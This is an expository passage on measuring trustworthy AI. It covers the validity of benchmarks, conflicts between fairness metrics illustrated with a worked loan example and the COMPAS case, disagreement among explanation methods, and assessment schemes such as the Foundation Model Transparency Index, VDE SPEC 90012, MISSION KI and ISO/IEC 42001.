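Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, set out four levels between a concept and a number. They adapt a scheme from political science, and their main example is measuring how much a language model's output demeans social groups:

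1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition. The team chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then lists patterns to look for, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, and defines the amount of demeaning text as the total number of occurrences.
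3. The measurement instruments are the means of counting. The team decides whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or paid online workers will read the outputs, and writes guidelines for them with examples and counterexamples.
4. The measurements are the counts that these readers produce from a particular sample of outputs.

The team has to test the counts before anyone uses them, and because there is no agreed correct answer, it needs several kinds of evidence. It can ask whether the method looks reasonable (face validity) and whether the definition covers what matters (content validity). People with disabilities might point out, for example, that the list omits calling them "inspirational". The counts should resemble those from another sound method (convergent validity) without simply tracking negative sentiment (discriminant validity). They should also help predict related facts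 (predictive validity) and fit what researchers already know, such as that demeaning text draws complaints (hypothesis validity). The team should also consider what happens when people act on the counts (consequential validity), since a filter built on them might suppress writing by the people it was meant to protect.

For someone writing a standard, the gap between the second and third levels matters most, because a patient group or a trade union can argue about a written definition but can do little with finished scoring code. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often appear to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes, relied on online workers who had only a high-level definition. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group was a stereotype, and could easily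 have decided differently.

Small choices also matter. Anyone testing whether a model repeats its training data word for word has to decide whether a match must be 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long to count, or 50. The same model could look much safer under the longer limit. One objection to the four-level method is that existing tests "kind of work" and everyone uses them. Wallach and colleagues reply that this isn't good enough now that the systems are widely used, but they concede that persuading the field to change will take a lot of work.

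### How 445 benchmarks define their subject

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmarks for language models define what they test. (Rismani and colleagues' paper is a different study with the same main title.) A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model screened out unsuitable ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445, recording how each defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

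Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the property they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the property had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. Benchmarks for alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, often tested contested properties such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

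These percentages are less exact than they look. Two experts independently reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That average covers all the questions, not only those about definitions, but it suggests that even specialists using the same questions often read a paper differently. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it includes no articles published after 2024.

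Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

- Define the property, state what the definition leaves out, and measure any components separately.
- Measure only that property, and control for other skills that affect the score.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the property.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused datasets.
- Check whether models have already seen the test material.
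- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the property.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It does well on definition because its makers describe both the problems and the reasoning they are meant to test. But solving the problems also takes reading comprehension, which Bean and colleagues would measure separately. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but less clearly a valid test of logical reasoning in general. The same distinction applies to trustworthiness. A test of whether a model refuses to give instructions for making weapons may be sound, but its result does not measure safety in general.

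### Three ways to write the definition

A standard can set one definition of a property for every system, which makes results comparable and gives providers certainty. This works well for properties whose meaning hardly varies, such as the energy a system uses per task. It works badly for fairness, because people's ideas of fairness vary so much. NIST points out that even a system with balanced predictions for different groups may be inaccessible to people with disabilities. A definition broad enough to cover every view would probably be too vague to test.

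Another option is to write a separate definition for each use. A melanoma detector would be fair if it missed cancers equally often on dark and light skin, while a CV-sorting tool would need a definition that refers to job applicants. Wallach and colleagues support part of the reasoning, saying that a test validated in one setting needs fresh validation in another. NIST is already preparing a version of its guidance for sectors such as energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The drawback is that each definition needs its own experts and negotiations, and new uses will appear faster than committees can meet.

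The standard could instead require providers to declare a definition, which assessors would then check. Jacobs and Wallach favour something close to this for contested concepts. They think it more practical to ask researchers to state which understanding of a concept they are using than to require everyone to share one, as some research traditions do before accepting a measurement. A declaration also works for products that no committee has considered. However, a provider can choose whichever definition its product already meets, and even honest providers with different definitions can publish results that buyers cannot compare.

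The standard should probably provide definitions for common, high-stakes uses and accept declared definitions elsewhere, under strict rules. The first item on Bean and colleagues' checklist could supply some of those rules: a precise definition, a stated scope, and separate measurement of components. The standard would also need to specify who may contest a declared definition, because an assessor who checks only for precision would have to approve one that equates care needs with care costs.

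### How a poor definition shows in the results

Poor definitions show up in test results. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and dropped eight that had technical problems or hardly distinguished between models.

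Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among benchmarks for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, the correlation between two rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. A buyer who chose the least biased model on one test could therefore find that it was among the more biased on another.

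Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are meant to. One question in BBQ, a popular bias test, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The passage doesn't say, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may name the man, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that this accuracy score is often the only bias result reported for recent commercial models. If so, a developer could improve a model's published bias score by making it better at reasoning, without changing its bias.

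The scoring method can also affect a benchmark's rankings more than the concept the benchmark is meant to measure. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-text answers tended to produce similar rankings whatever they were supposed to measure. In one analysis, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Bias may have several parts that vary independently, and Desai and colleagues say that without precise definitions they cannot tell a faulty measurement from a disagreement about meaning. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on many tests at once. Tests of a clear concept can agree, however. OR-Bench, one of several tests designed specifically to catch models that refuse harmless requests, agreed far more closely with other tests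 of over-refusal than with any test of ability.

The full study took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips, but Desai and colleagues have published all the scores. A committee drafting a bias test could run its test on some of the same models and compare the resulting rankings with those from the published scores before settling the wording of its standard.

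## Choosing a metric when several conflict

A committee that has defined fairness for one use still has to pick a formula, and fairness has more formulas than any other principle. McCormack and Bendechache sort them into families. Group metrics compare results between groups such as men and women. Individual and counterfactual metrics test whether similar people get similar results, or whether a person's result would change if they belonged to another group. Intersectional metrics cover several characteristics at once, such as race and gender. The best-known conflicts are between group metrics, and they can arise even in a small lending example.

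### One set of loan decisions, different verdicts

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 700 in A and 500 in B would repay. In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

Each applicant falls into one of four categories. True positives (TP) are approved applicants who would repay, 560 in A and 400 in B. False positives (FP) are approved applicants who would not repay, 60 in A and 100 in B. False negatives (FN) are refused applicants who would have repaid, 140 in A and 100 in B. True negatives (TN) are refused applicants who would not have repaid, 240 in A and 400 in B. The common group metrics are ratios calculated from these counts.

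| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 620/1,000 = 62% | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| True-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 560/700 = 80% | 400/500 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 60/300 = 20% | 100/500 = 20% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 560/620 = 90.3% | 400/500 = 80% |

An assessor who compares true- and false-positive rates finds no difference between the groups and passes the model. A second assessor divides B's selection rate by A's and gets 0.806. This just clears the four-fifths rule, a convention from US employment law that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though with so few applicants, chance alone could move the ratio across that line. A third assessor, who wants equal precision, fails the model because about one in ten approved borrowers in A would default, compared with one in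 five in B.

Which group is worse off also depends on the metric. B is worse off by selection rate, because a smaller share of its applicants get loans, but A is worse off by precision, because the bank is applying a looser standard to B. If the bank tightened its standard for B, it would approve even fewer of B's applicants and the selection-rate ratio would fall.

### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these quantities:

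FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision. FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of good applicants whom the model refuses, which is 20% here. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who would repay.

The equation follows from counting. Of N applicants, Np would repay, and the model approves Np(1 − FNR) of them. For each of these good approvals there are (1 − PPV)/PPV bad ones, or 0.107 in A and 0.25 in B. Multiplying the number of good approvals by this ratio gives the number of bad approvals. Dividing that by N(1 − p), the number of applicants who would not repay, gives the false-positive rate, which is 2.33 × 0.107 × 0.8 = 0.2 in A and 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in B.

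Because p differs between the groups, their false-positive rates must differ if their precision and false-negative rates are equal. If the bank requires 90.3% precision in B as well, while still approving 80% of B's good applicants, B's false-positive rate has to fall to 8.6%, or about 43 people out of 500, while A's stays at 20%. The bank would then approve only 443 people in B, and the selection-rate ratio would drop to 0.714, or 5/7, which is the ratio of the two base rates. These two ratios are equal whenever the groups have the same precision and false-negative rate, because a selection rate equals p × (1 − FNR)/PPV.

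Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions for models that output a probability. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who are given a 70% chance of repaying a loan do repay it. Balance for the positive class means that people who would repay get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who would not. All three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the model can predict perfectly. The theorem covers any way of producing the scores, so it also applies to scores assigned by loan officers.

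For a yes-or-no decision, Chouldechova's equation is slightly less restrictive. A model that never approved a bad borrower would have 100% precision and a false-positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it refused many good borrowers. Few banks could afford the business lost by being that cautious.

Perfect prediction does not equalise selection rates, however. A flawless model would approve 700 people in A and 500 in B, a ratio of 0.714, and would fail the four-fifths rule that the imperfect model passed. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true- and false-positive rates, which is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 in the example. The gap disappears only if the base rates match or the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make it useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a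 general version of this result for scores.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Flores and colleagues added that the scores were calibrated.

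Chouldechova showed that these findings were compatible. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, the base rate of reoffending (the "positive" outcome) was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because the base rates differed, equal precision made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but a large imbalance remained at the higher cut-off they preferred.

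Chouldechova also calculated how much such an imbalance can harm people. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence and the false-positive rates differ by 20 percentage points (both figures are invented), people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 months longer in one group than in the other. This explains why error rates matter when a high score leads to punishment, but it does not prove that they are the right metric for every tool.

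### Replies to the impossibility result

In reply, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners are usually content with small differences rather than exact equality, and that allowing these differences makes many more models acceptable. Their experiments on five real datasets supported this. A practitioner who knows the base rates and the differences she will tolerate can also check whether a suitable combination of error rates exists before building a model.

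Suppose the bank tolerates gaps of up to 6 percentage points. A model that treated A as before but approved 85% of B's good applicants and 15% of its bad ones would qualify. The true- and false-positive rates would each differ by 5 points, and precision would be 85% in B against 90.3% in A. The bank would still approve 500 people in B, so the selection-rate ratio would stay at 0.806. But the model would have to predict better for B than for A, and a bank with little data on B may be unable to build it, even though the arithmetic allows it.

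Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem, which seems to leave less room. If all three conditions nearly hold, the situation must be close to perfect prediction or equal base rates. How close depends on the numbers. For calibration and the two balance conditions, *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that the violations, suitably weighted, must add up to at least the gap in base rates times the average error of the scores. With a gap of 0.2 and scores that miss the true outcome by 0.3 on average, the minimum is 0.06, which a bank might well accept. If the gap were 0.4, the minimum would be 0.12.

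A more accurate model also reduces the conflict between calibration and balance. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that the weighted violations of the two criteria add up to the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the people with one outcome and its share of those with the other. This holds for yes-or-no outcomes when the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole.

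In the loan example, group A makes up 58.3% of those who would repay and 37.5% of those who would not, a difference of 0.208. Calculating the mean squared error requires a probability for each decision, so approval becomes 0.857 and refusal 0.273, the shares of approved and refused applicants who would repay. The error is then 0.156, and multiplying it by the difference gives a total of about 0.032. Because the error rates are equal across groups, the whole total is miscalibration. Part of it comes from the gap in precision, and the rest from a gap among refused applicants, of whom 37% would have repaid in A and 20% in B.

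A fairness fix that leaves the model's accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one metric to another. Elzayn and Goldin tried methods from the toolkits Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 on the COMPAS data, and found that methods that reduced one fairness violation tended to increase another. These methods also tended to raise the total violation, because they made the model less accurate.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness improve together in such tasks, but this holds only for the metrics in their equation. If the bank's model approved 90% of good applicants and 10% of bad ones, the gap in precision would shrink from 10.3 points to 5.5. But the selection-rate ratio would worsen from 0.806 to 0.758, because approvals would rise to 660 in A and stay at 500 in B. Better prediction would have eased the dispute over COMPAS, but it will not satisfy a regulator who looks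 at selection rates.

The conflict may also disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as the share of a loan that a borrower repays. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which an imperfect model satisfies both calibration and balance even though the groups differ. The groups in their case differ in outcome only through the same coarse feature that the model uses, which is a rather special condition.

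Changing the data to equalise base rates is a riskier way to resolve the conflict between metrics. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who did this by resampling hiring data. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but a check against audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

None of these replies removes the need to choose between metrics, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners must decide explicitly which trade-offs to make in their own field.

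### A mortgage study that built its own comparison

Lee and Floridi (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, tried to make such a choice with real data. They sampled US mortgage records for 2011, taking 50,000 approved and 50,000 refused applications by black and non-Hispanic white applicants. They trained five kinds of model to predict the lenders' decisions without using race or sex, and calculated the standard fairness metrics.

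The selection-rate ratio in the sample was 0.558, from approval rates of 29% for black applicants and 52% for white ones. But half the applications in the sample were refusals, while lenders in the full data approved 75.6%. Weighting the sample to match that overall rate gives approval rates of about 56% and 77%, and a ratio just over 0.7. Lee and Floridi say they are demonstrating a method, not measuring discrimination, but the difference shows how much even the simplest metric depends on the sample.

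They found the existing metrics unsuitable for several reasons. Selection rates don't reflect whether applicants can repay. Error rates do, but nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Both also fail to capture discrimination that occurred before the data existed, for example if lenders advertised less in neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

Metrics that compare similar individuals are hard to apply when a feature reflects both risk and race. An earlier study found that advisers more often steered minority borrowers towards loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which cost more to finance. In Lee and Floridi's data, an otherwise typical applicant with such a loan had a 36% probability of being black, compared with 19% for one without. If two applicants differ only in loan type, it is unclear whether a fair model should treat them as similar.

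Lee and Floridi's last objection is that a lender cannot tell from the metrics alone whether a trade-off between them is worth making. Switching models might, for example, improve one metric by 15 percentage points and worsen another by 30.

They therefore imagined a lender with $1 billion to lend and compared the models on financial inclusion, estimated as the expected value of the loans, and on the share of black applicants refused. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, beat a simpler probability model called naive Bayes on both. Its refusal rate for black applicants was 10.7 percentage points lower, and it added about $55 million in expected value, equivalent to 368 typical loans. The choice between a single decision tree and logistic regression was harder because the tree added $15.6 million, or about 103 loans, but its refusal rate for black applicants was 3.8 points higher.

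A lender's board can debate 103 loans against 3.8 points more sensibly than it can debate a table of fairness scores. But the two outcome measures have weaknesses. The data did not record who defaulted, so Lee and Floridi assumed that every approved applicant repaid and every refused one would have defaulted. Their measure of inclusion is therefore the model's accuracy at copying past decisions, multiplied by $1 billion, and any discrimination in those decisions counts as correct. The refusal rate does not reflect ability to repay, which was their own objection to selection rates. They acknowledge the limits of the data and say that others can replace the assumptions. A bank with its own repayment records could do so for the loans it approved.

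### Explanations that disagree

Fairness metrics have clear meanings, so an assessor can calculate exactly how they conflict. Explanation methods, which companies use as evidence of transparency, are less clearly defined. McCormack and Bendechache report that researchers have not agreed on what counts as an explanation of an opaque model.

Suppose a refused applicant asks which facts counted against her. An attribution method scores each feature, such as income or past debts, by its contribution to the prediction. LIME varies her data many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the prediction among the features. Gradient methods start from how much a tiny change in each feature changes the output.

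In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including COMPAS and a set of German credit records. They asked 25 data scientists what counts as disagreement and used the answers to define six measures of it. These include the share of top features that two explanations have in common, whether those features have the same rank or push the prediction in the same direction, and the correlation between the two full rankings.

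The methods often disagreed, but to very different degrees. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposing rankings (a negative correlation) for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on which regions mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods applied to single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

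Some of the apparent agreement is an artefact of the small number of features. The COMPAS data had only seven, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three features, so the proportion shared could not fall below 0.6, however much the methods differed.

Of the 25 data scientists, 21 had often encountered such disagreements. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had encountered these disagreements at work how they resolved them. Seven had a personal rule, such as preferring the more recent method, five had no clear answer, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation reflected the model. Checking an explanation directly would require knowing which features the model relied on, and that information is usually unavailable.

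Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, because the methods calculate different things. In their example, a model has one input x and output 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply at first and then flattens out. At x = 1 the slope is only 0.034, so a gradient method rates the feature as almost irrelevant. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes on the way from 0 to 1, gives it 0.993, which is the whole output. If x were income, an applicant could correctly conclude from the first number that earning slightly more would hardly matter, and from the second that having an income at all mattered a great deal.

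Newer studies have found that explanations can also change when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP explanations differed between types of model that made the same predictions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the type of model fixed and replaced the exact values of one feature with ranges, as when a form asks for an age band. In one condition, 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP values although the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of features hardly changed, so this is less of a concern for anyone who needs only the ranking. The study covered one dataset and one feature, so the 94% may not apply to other systems.

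A criterion for explanations therefore has to specify the quantity as well as the method. Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks for an assessor to make before reporting that two methods disagree. The assessor confirms that both explain the same output with the same features, compares what each treats as a missing feature or a starting point, and measures how far each result is from a more exact calculation. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a substantive disagreement. To test methods against a known answer, Bastings and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey describe, planted a shortcut in the training text, confirmed that the model used it, and checked whether each method ranked it near the top. An assessor could do the same with a loan model, though success with a planted shortcut does not prove that the method will find a subtler one.

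Tools that score the faithfulness of explanations cannot replace these checks. Sarpong and Commey report that such scores often agree poorly with each other, so the best explanation method on one may be the worst on another. A provider that can choose both the method and the score has many chances to find a combination that makes its system look good. Researchers have even built discriminatory models whose LIME and SHAP explanations look innocent.

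### How to choose and justify a metric

The work above suggests an order of steps for writing a criterion. The examples concern fairness, but most of the steps also apply to explanations.

1. Identify the decision and the harm. The same error can matter in different ways. If a high-risk score leads to a longer sentence, false positives do the damage. If it leads to extra tutoring, as in a school example from Bell and colleagues, the worst error is to miss a pupil who needs help. For loans, one serious harm is refusing people who would repay, which points to the true-positive rate. Approving people who cannot repay also harms them, so the false-positive rate belongs beside it.
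2. Check that the data can support the metric. A bank does not learn whether refused applicants would have repaid. Lee and Floridi suggest that lenders who think their data overstate the risk of black borrowers should lend to more of them, which would gradually supply some of the missing outcomes. Until then, any true-positive rate is an estimate, and the bank should explain how it made it.
3. Calculate what is possible. The base rates and the tolerated gaps show whether several metrics can hold together. If they can, the criterion should require all the relevant ones, and nobody has to give one up.
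4. Compare real alternatives. The bank should test several models, and its current procedure, on the chosen metric and on the ones it rejected. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports several fairness metrics side by side for this reason, since a single one can hide the trade-off. The bank should also translate the differences into loans and refusals, as Lee and Floridi did.
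5. Involve the people affected. Bell and colleagues mention a decision aid called the Fairness Tree, which helps users narrow down the metrics, but they think conversations with those whom the system affects are still necessary. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* gives a reason: mathematical definitions often bear little resemblance to what people consider fair in a particular situation.
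6. Fix the choice in writing before testing the final product. The record should contain the formula, the population, the reason for the choice and the name of whoever made it. It must also define a "positive". In the loan example a false positive is a bad borrower whom the bank approves, but in Lee and Floridi's paper it is a good borrower whom the lender refuses. Two assessors who both reported "the false-positive rate" could be counting opposite mistakes.

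The invented bank might record that it chose equal true- and false-positive rates because applicants with the same ability to repay should have the same chance of a loan. It would then disclose that the selection-rate ratio is 0.806 and that precision is 10.3 points lower in group B. A critic could still object that the bank should have given more weight to equal access, but both sides would have the same figures and would be arguing about the bank's stated reason.

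## Judging properties that have no metric

The invented bank could defend its fairness metric with counts of approved and refused applicants. It has no similar counts for accountability or for how well its loan officers oversee the model. McCormack and Bendechache found that several parts of trustworthy AI have no metric at all. Assessors instead use indicators such as documents, logs and named responsibilities. Some accept the company's answers, while others grade what they find against a published scale.

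### The EU's self-assessment list

ALTAI, the EU expert group's checklist, arranges its questions under the seven requirements. A company first considers how its system could affect people's fundamental rights. A team then answers the questions, and it should include developers, lawyers, managers and staff who work with the system. The questions on human oversight, for example, cover whether the people in charge are trained for the role, whether they can safely stop the system, and whether the company does anything to prevent over-reliance on it. The web version turns the answers into a chart and a list of recommendations.

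This could help the bank if nobody there had thought about over-reliance. But a "yes" to the training question could mean a half-hour slide show or a course in which officers practise spotting bad recommendations. ALTAI has no pass mark, nobody outside the company has to check the answers, and the people answering usually have a reason to prefer "yes". The chart records what a team believes about its own system, which helps it plan improvements but gives a customer little to rely on.

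### Counting what companies disclose

A checklist is more useful to outsiders if each item is something they can look up. The Foundation Model Transparency Index applies this idea to companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Its first edition (2023) was meant to encourage developers to share more and to let observers follow changes over time.

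*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 concern its use and the company's policies. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure.

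The scoring has three stages:

1. Collect the information. Seven companies wrote reports that addressed every indicator. For the other six, the team searched public documents, with help from an AI agent.
2. Award the points. Two team members independently decide whether a company has earned the point for each indicator, and discuss any disagreement until they reach consensus.
3. Let the company respond. Companies see their initial scores and can clarify or add to their disclosures. In 2025 this stage raised scores by an average of 9.7 points.

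A company's score is its final point total. IBM scored highest in 2025, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team searched public information |
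| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same indicators, but companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | 55 new indicators, 36 adapted and 9 unchanged; reports from 7 companies |

Wan and colleagues interpret the fall in 2025 as a loss of transparency. Some of it clearly is. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the team also made several indicators stricter. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, and now has to list the capabilities for which it specifically optimised the model. Only nine indicators stayed the same, so the 17-point drop in the average does not measure how much less companies disclose. The rise in 2024 has a similar problem, because companies could earn points that year by putting new information in the reports they submitted.

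Counting disclosures does show what the public can and cannot find out. In 2025, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model.

The count is a poor guide to the model itself. A developer earns a point for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results, whatever they are, so a company with alarming results could outscore one that has a safer model but publishes nothing. Since 2025, a developer can also earn the point for energy use by stating that it does not have the figure and naming the supplier that does. That honesty arguably deserves some credit, but a reader who sees the point may assume that the figure is public.

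### From a value to a letter grade

Yes-or-no points cannot separate thorough records from barely adequate ones. VDE, a German association for electrical and information technology, wanted a finer scale and modelled it on the A-to-G energy labels on household appliances (VDE, 2022). Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote the resulting document, VDE SPEC 90012, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, with a group that included Bosch, BASF, Siemens and SAP.

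VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a broad concern, and the document covers five: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each value has several criteria, which here just means parts of the value. Each criterion has indicators, phrased as questions, and each indicator has a row of observables, which describe what an assessor might find. The observable that best matches what the assessor finds determines the grade, from A (fully met) to G (not met at all).

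Suppose the bank's tool recommends a decision on each loan and an officer makes the final one. The three criteria for accountability are processes during the system's life, the institution's liability, and human oversight. The assessor drops the indicators for other forms of oversight and for systems that keep learning in use, leaving seven indicators.

| Criterion | Indicator | What the assessor finds | Grade |
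|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | Records of data collection | Complete, but poorly organised and open only to the authorities | B |
| Processes | Records of development and training | Complete, with version control, but no means of restoring an old version | B |
| Processes | Tracing the system's components | Possible with extra work | C |
| Liability | Channel for feedback and information | Gives standardised information only | C |
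| Liability | Access to that channel | Users only | B |
| Oversight | Expertise an officer needs | The bank has documented what it takes to check a recommendation's plausibility | B |
| Oversight | Effort needed to understand the tool | Officers need a guided introduction | C |

To combine the grades, the assessor converts A to 0, B to 1 and so on up to 6 for G, then takes a rounded average for each criterion. Processes average 1.33, which rounds to 1, a B. Liability and oversight both average 1.5, which rounds up to 2, a C. The average of the three criteria is 1.67, so the bank gets a C for accountability. (The document's instruction is to round "to the next integer", which probably means the nearest. An assessor who always rounded up would give processes a C, but the final grade would be the same.)

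The advantage over ALTAI is that a reader can trace the C back to seven findings and dispute any of them. Two of the findings are questionable. The first gives a B to a feedback channel that is open only to users. The users of this tool are the loan officers, so refused applicants have no access to the channel. The second is the grade for effort, which is a B if officers understand the tool after "a short time period" and a C if they need a guided introduction. If officers attend a two-hour session, either grade is defensible. A second assessor who chose B would raise the oversight grade to a B, which would also raise the bank's grade for accountability.

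Hauschke and Hildebrandt acknowledge that the observables do not follow logically from the values. They quote the 2020 report that introduced the method to show that each step down requires a new normative decision. They also set no minimum grade, so a buyer or authority has to decide whether a C is good enough.

### MISSION KI

A newer German scheme adds the missing minimum. MISSION KI, a government-funded initiative, released a voluntary quality standard in November 2025 for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. VDE's *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025) names VDE, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS as its developers. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the procedure, which a company can carry out itself:

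1. Describe the use, including the system's purpose, components and surroundings.
2. Analyse protection needs. The company rates each requirement as a high, moderate or low need for this use, or drops it as irrelevant. For software that distributes electricity, non-discrimination matters little but transparency matters a lot, because operators and regulators must be able to check its decisions. Reliability always applies.
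3. Grade the observables from A to D, with documents and technical tests as evidence.
4. Compare the combined grades with the protection needs. A high need, for example, requires an A.
5. Write a report and monitor whether it remains valid. The result covers one version of the system and lapses if the purpose changes, the system changes significantly, or outside conditions shift materially.

Tying the required grade to the use improves on a scale with no minimum, and the expiry rule suits software that changes often. However, the OECD entry is inconsistent about the pass rule. In one place the system must reach the required grade on every criterion, and in another on each of the six values. Under the second rule, a strong criterion could compensate for a weak one within the same value. A pass also doesn't quantify the remaining risk.

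The six values are data quality and protection, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and cybersecurity. Two of the EU's seven requirements, accountability and societal and environmental well-being, have no dimension of their own. VDE SPEC 90012 covers social impact somewhat better, as it includes criteria for working conditions in the supply chain and ecological sustainability under fairness.

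External validation is optional. A company that wants help can hire VDE, which guides clients through the assessment and documents the results jointly with them, according to its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026). VDE helped write the standard and knows it well, but buyers should not treat a jointly written report as an independent assessment.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

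Companies can choose to have an outside body certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. The certification body reads the company's policies, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow them. It looks for assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits, and reviews by senior management. A certificate means that the auditors found such a system in operation in the part of the company it covers.

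For the bank, this would be evidence that someone is responsible for assessing how the loan model affects applicants, and that the assessment takes place. The auditors do not certify the model's error rates or the conclusions the bank drew from its assessment. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard as high-level guidance for complying with the AI Act. That description is generous, since the quality management system the Act requires has its own European standard, EN 18286 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

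### Can people assess AI by hand?

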